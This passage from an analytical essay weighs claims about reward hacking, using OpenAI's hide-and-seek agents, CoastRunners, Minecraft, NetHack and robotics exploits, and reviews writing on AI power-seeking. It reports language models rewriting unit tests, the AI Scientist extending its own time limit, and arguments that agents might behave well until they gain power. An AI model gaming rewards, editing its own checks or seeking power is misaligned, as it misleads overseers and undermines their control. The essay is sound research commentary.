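The hide-and-seek agents began with no skills, and their training objective did not penalize them for moving away from their early behavior. A critic could argue that such agents were bound to keep changing, and that developers who start from a pretrained model have less to worry about.

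The random start doesn't explain much of the move from ramp defense to surfing, because by then the agents had played 110 million games and had long stopped moving at random. The missing KL penalty matters more, but developers often train pretrained language models with a small KL penalty or none. Such models have found simple exploits within a few hundred training steps.

Pretraining can lead an agent into an exploit or keep it out of one. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that OpenAI first trained to imitate human players in online videos, then trained further with reinforcement learning. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory too quickly, the item appears in the inventory without having been made. The player can't use the item, but OpenAI's reward function counted it. The agent learned to collect reward for these phantom items. Without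 a real crafting table, it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe, one of the game's simplest tools.

OpenAI also tried a version that had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably make crafting tables and basic tools. This agent didn't pursue phantom items. The researchers think it already knew the basics well enough to go on to earn reward for better tools. Phantom items don't allow that, so taking one brought quick reward but meant giving up more later.

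So the starting point can determine whether exploiting a loophole increases reward at all, which makes it risky to predict how far a pretrained model will drift from the hide-and-seek results. Settled behavior still isn't much more reassuring, because the developer would have to know that the model's particular starting point keeps it away from the remaining exploits. Both Minecraft agents had learned from human players, but only one avoided the trick.

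### Competition kept changing the problem

Competition is a bigger difference between hide-and-seek and most other training. OpenAI never changed the reward rule, but the hiders changed what seekers had to do to earn reward. Surfing became worthwhile only because the hiders had locked the ramps. In a fixed task, no opponent changes what earns reward, so an agent that has stopped improving may have nothing pushing it to change strategy. A plateau would then be better evidence than in hide-and-seek that the agent has finished learning.

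Agents can find exploits without a learning opponent. In a 2016 case that Dharna and colleagues retell, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score as the reward. Players get points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and hitting other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

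A simulated humanoid found a stranger way to move in a standard robotics test, where it has to walk forward as fast as possible. The simulation ends a trial when the humanoid's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and helps the humanoid learn, because otherwise the thrashing after a fall would count partly against the ten seconds of good walking before it.

In work published in 2024, Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the cutoff to see what else the robot would do. Their method, PPGA, rewards a robot for behavior it hasn't shown before. They used it to look for gaits with every amount of foot contact, from feet that never leave the ground to feet that never touch it. The robot came close to the last of these, which they had assumed was impossible, by falling over immediately and pushing itself along with its hips. It held its torso and hands in the air and hardly touched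 the ground with either foot.

The humanoid example shows that an agent can surprise its designers without an opponent, but it only partly answers the objection about competition, because PPGA's search for novelty kept pushing the robot to try new things, much as the hiders' defenses pushed the seekers. The researchers had also just changed the environment. Sliding along the ground would have ended the trial while the cutoff was in place, so the exploit wasn't available when the robot was walking earlier.

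CoastRunners is a clearer example of a fixed task, since the agent only pursued the score. But Dharna and colleagues don't say how long the boat or the humanoid took to find its exploit, so neither case shows that exploits appear late in single-agent training.

An agent's situation can change as it learns, even if the task is fixed. In a note to his essay *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo suggests that challenges in a complex environment could play a similar role to challenges from other agents. For example, an agent that learns to open a door has a new room to deal with. The agent's progress can also change which strategies earn the most reward. In the LeetCode experiments, language models returned to rewriting the tests after a period of mostly honest attempts, although the problems and the reward hadn't changed.

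The modest claim is therefore strongest for competitive training and for environments where new skills lead to new situations, and weaker for a simple, fixed task with a long plateau.

### Training reinforces only what agents try

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that agents try, so they will not learn an exploit that none of them happens to try, however much reward it would bring.

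This is a decisive objection to the strong claim, at least for any amount of training a developer could afford. The hide-and-seek system played almost 4 million games an hour, with an average of two seekers per game. If a seeker had a one-in-a-trillion chance of using some exploit in a game, the system would have needed more than 14 years, on average, to produce it once. The Go program KataGo also did not find the encircling attack during an enormous self-play run, although any copy that used it would have won.

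No result could count against the strong claim if its defenders explained every missed exploit, including those in these runs, by saying that training was too short.

The objection weakens the modest claim less, because what agents try depends on the training method. Agents trained with one method may easily find an exploit that agents trained with another miss for years. Dharna and colleagues give an example from NetHack, a text-based dungeon exploration game. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods often failed to reach her. Klissarov's team added a reward for whatever a language model judged to be progress in the game, and its agent reached her 40% of the time.

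The researchers looked at the games and found that the agent never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. In NetHack, this makes the player's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The software that checked for success then detected the Oracle's symbol beside the agent and gave the reward.

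None of the earlier algorithms tested in this environment had found the trick. Klissarov's team suspects that its method explored more deeply and so ran into rarer features of the game. If so, the earlier agents missed the trick mostly because they explored poorly.

Something similar could have happened in hide-and-seek. Agents trained with small batches never reached ramp defense within the number of games OpenAI allotted them. A team that had trained only those agents would have had even less reason to suspect that seekers could ride boxes.

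### Researchers report the exploits they find

Published exploits are a biased sample because researchers like to describe agents that found unexpected loopholes but rarely write up agents that behaved as expected.

Dharna and colleagues nevertheless think exploits are very common, and call inventive and even mischievous behavior "the rule and not the exception", because quite different methods keep finding similar tricks. For instance, before the humanoid slid along on its hips, an evolutionary algorithm had produced a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved without using its feet. They add that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions, and advise against trusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

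Their collection can't establish how common exploits are. It contains 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers, chosen because they were surprising. It doesn't include the number of other training runs those researchers carried out, so we can't tell whether the 26 surprises came from, say, 50 runs or 50,000. A loophole can also exist without an agent ever using it. Dharna and colleagues say that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently.

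Results are more mixed in experiments that count every run. Only two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, and EleutherAI had trouble training models to hack even when it tried. By contrast, many of the best-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of trying to finish the game.

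The bias can also run the other way, because researchers can't report exploits they haven't noticed. Jakob Foerster worked on the StarCraft II agents that let the game's built-in player fight for them. He told Dharna and colleagues that the rising reward made training seem to be going as planned. His team noticed the trick only when it looked at how the agents behaved.

Knowing how often exploits appear late would be more useful for the argument about settled behavior. We know when box surfing appeared partly because OpenAI happened to keep training. The teams that later reproduced the first four stages stopped at ramp defense, and OpenAI might have done the same. Nobody seems to have collected runs that continued long after a plateau and counted how many produced something new, so we can't estimate a typical value of $M$ from the existing cases.

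### OpenAI expected no seventh stage

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the range of strategies in their game is "inherently bounded" and will probably not go beyond the six they found. If they are right, longer training would have found no more loopholes in their game, even though their experiment inspired the argument that longer training finds more.

This objection doesn't contradict the strong claim, which is that training finds the loopholes that increase reward, not that there is always another one. It is also consistent with the modest claim, since surfing had already shown that settled behavior could be misleading. The objection does count against a third idea, that agents will keep finding exploits for as long as they are trained, because a game with a few boxes and two ramps may run out of loopholes.

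But OpenAI had little evidence that the agents had stopped finding new strategies. They played about 40 million games after surf defense appeared without finding another, but the table above shows that this is too short a stretch to rule out a discovery that takes as long as surfing did. The hiders' reward was also still falling, so play had not fully settled.

If hiders could still push ramps through the outer wall in the final version of the game, they had at least one better defense left to learn. The game would then have allowed more than OpenAI predicted, though the agents might not have found that defense even with longer training.

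### How writers on AI risk have used hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the blog post that announced the results, presented them as a hopeful sign that agents adapting to each other might one day produce "extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Several writers on AI risk have since used the experiment as a warning. They mostly refer to the forts and ramps, and don't rely on box surfing appearing late.

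Joe Carlsmith uses the experiment most carefully. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) examines instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power and resources because these are useful for so many goals. He cites hide-and-seek as an early example of AI systems discovering that resources are useful, since the agents learned to take control of boxes and ramps without any direct reward for it.

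Carlsmith mentions box surfing only in a footnote. In another footnote, he notes that the hiders had little direct use for the ramps but locked or removed them to keep the seekers from using them. He suggests something similar could matter if AI systems and humans became adversaries.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for caution. The environment was very simple, and it's unclear how much the agents planned. OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage them from taking control of objects, and seems to have wanted to see whether they would use tools. These caveats matter because his main hypothesis is about systems that understand how power would help them and plan accordingly. The hide-and-seek agents could have learned to lock ramps just because locking had led to more reward.

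*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further by describing tool use as an instrumental goal that the hiders learned and that made them more powerful. It then argues that more intelligent agents might come to seek power in the same way. The evidence doesn't show that tool use was a goal, because Baker and colleagues didn't test what the agents were aiming for.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the hide-and-seek experiment as an example of AI systems keeping their options open. It is a better example of resource control. Hiders that lock the boxes limit what the seekers can do, but they then shut themselves in a fort and give up most of their own freedom to move.

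Philosopher David Thorstad is skeptical of this kind of inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doesn't discuss hide-and-seek, but he separates three claims that bear on it:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

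Thorstad argues that the usual arguments don't establish the last claim, which predictions of catastrophe require. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that many of the standard examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal depend on very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests.

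Hide-and-seek supports the claim that control can be useful, and it shows that some agents will learn to take control without a direct reward for it. It offers almost no support for the claim about catastrophe, because the hiders had no competing values and locking another box took only time.

Thorstad expects more capable systems to understand what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model would act while pursuing a reward. Dharna and colleagues describe the AI Scientist, a system built on language models that runs its own experiments. When one experiment hit a two-hour time limit, the system edited the code to allow four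 hours instead of making the experiment run faster. Changing a time limit is far less serious than seizing power, so this example doesn't support the claim about catastrophe.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue more broadly in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that highly capable AI systems trained like today's best models could learn to deceive people for higher reward and develop goals that conflict with human interests.

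Ngo's essay *Multi-agent safety* is closer to hide-and-seek, although it doesn't mention the experiment. He predicts that when agents develop through an autocurriculum, the reward won't directly encourage their most intelligent behavior. Agents competing for virtual food, for example, might learn to form coalitions or work out the physics of their world. His main worry is motivation. If gathering resources helps an agent throughout a long training run, a little extra training on a real job may not remove the habit. The agent might instead learn to behave well until it has more power. Hide-and-seek fits his prediction about behavior but provides no evidence on motivation.

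In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo lists the possibility that standard safety methods won't work in multi-agent training, because most of them depend on designing a safe reward. He thinks all eight claims are worth investigating but doesn't believe that all of them are true as stated. On the difficulty of designing rewards, he draws on *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). That paper is about open-ended search, in which a system keeps producing new behavior instead of working toward one fixed solution. Ecoffet and his coauthors write that the starting conditions can be so far removed from the eventual results that predicting the effects of even a small change may seem hopeless.

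Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that such systems may have regularities that researchers could learn to predict, and ask how similar the results would be if the same process ran again. Hide-and-seek provides a little evidence on this question, since Baker and colleagues report the same six stages in three independent runs. Surfing, though surprising, was therefore apparently not a fluke. Fewer stages appeared in some versions of the game with less randomization, so a completed run may be a poor guide to what agents will do in a changed environment.
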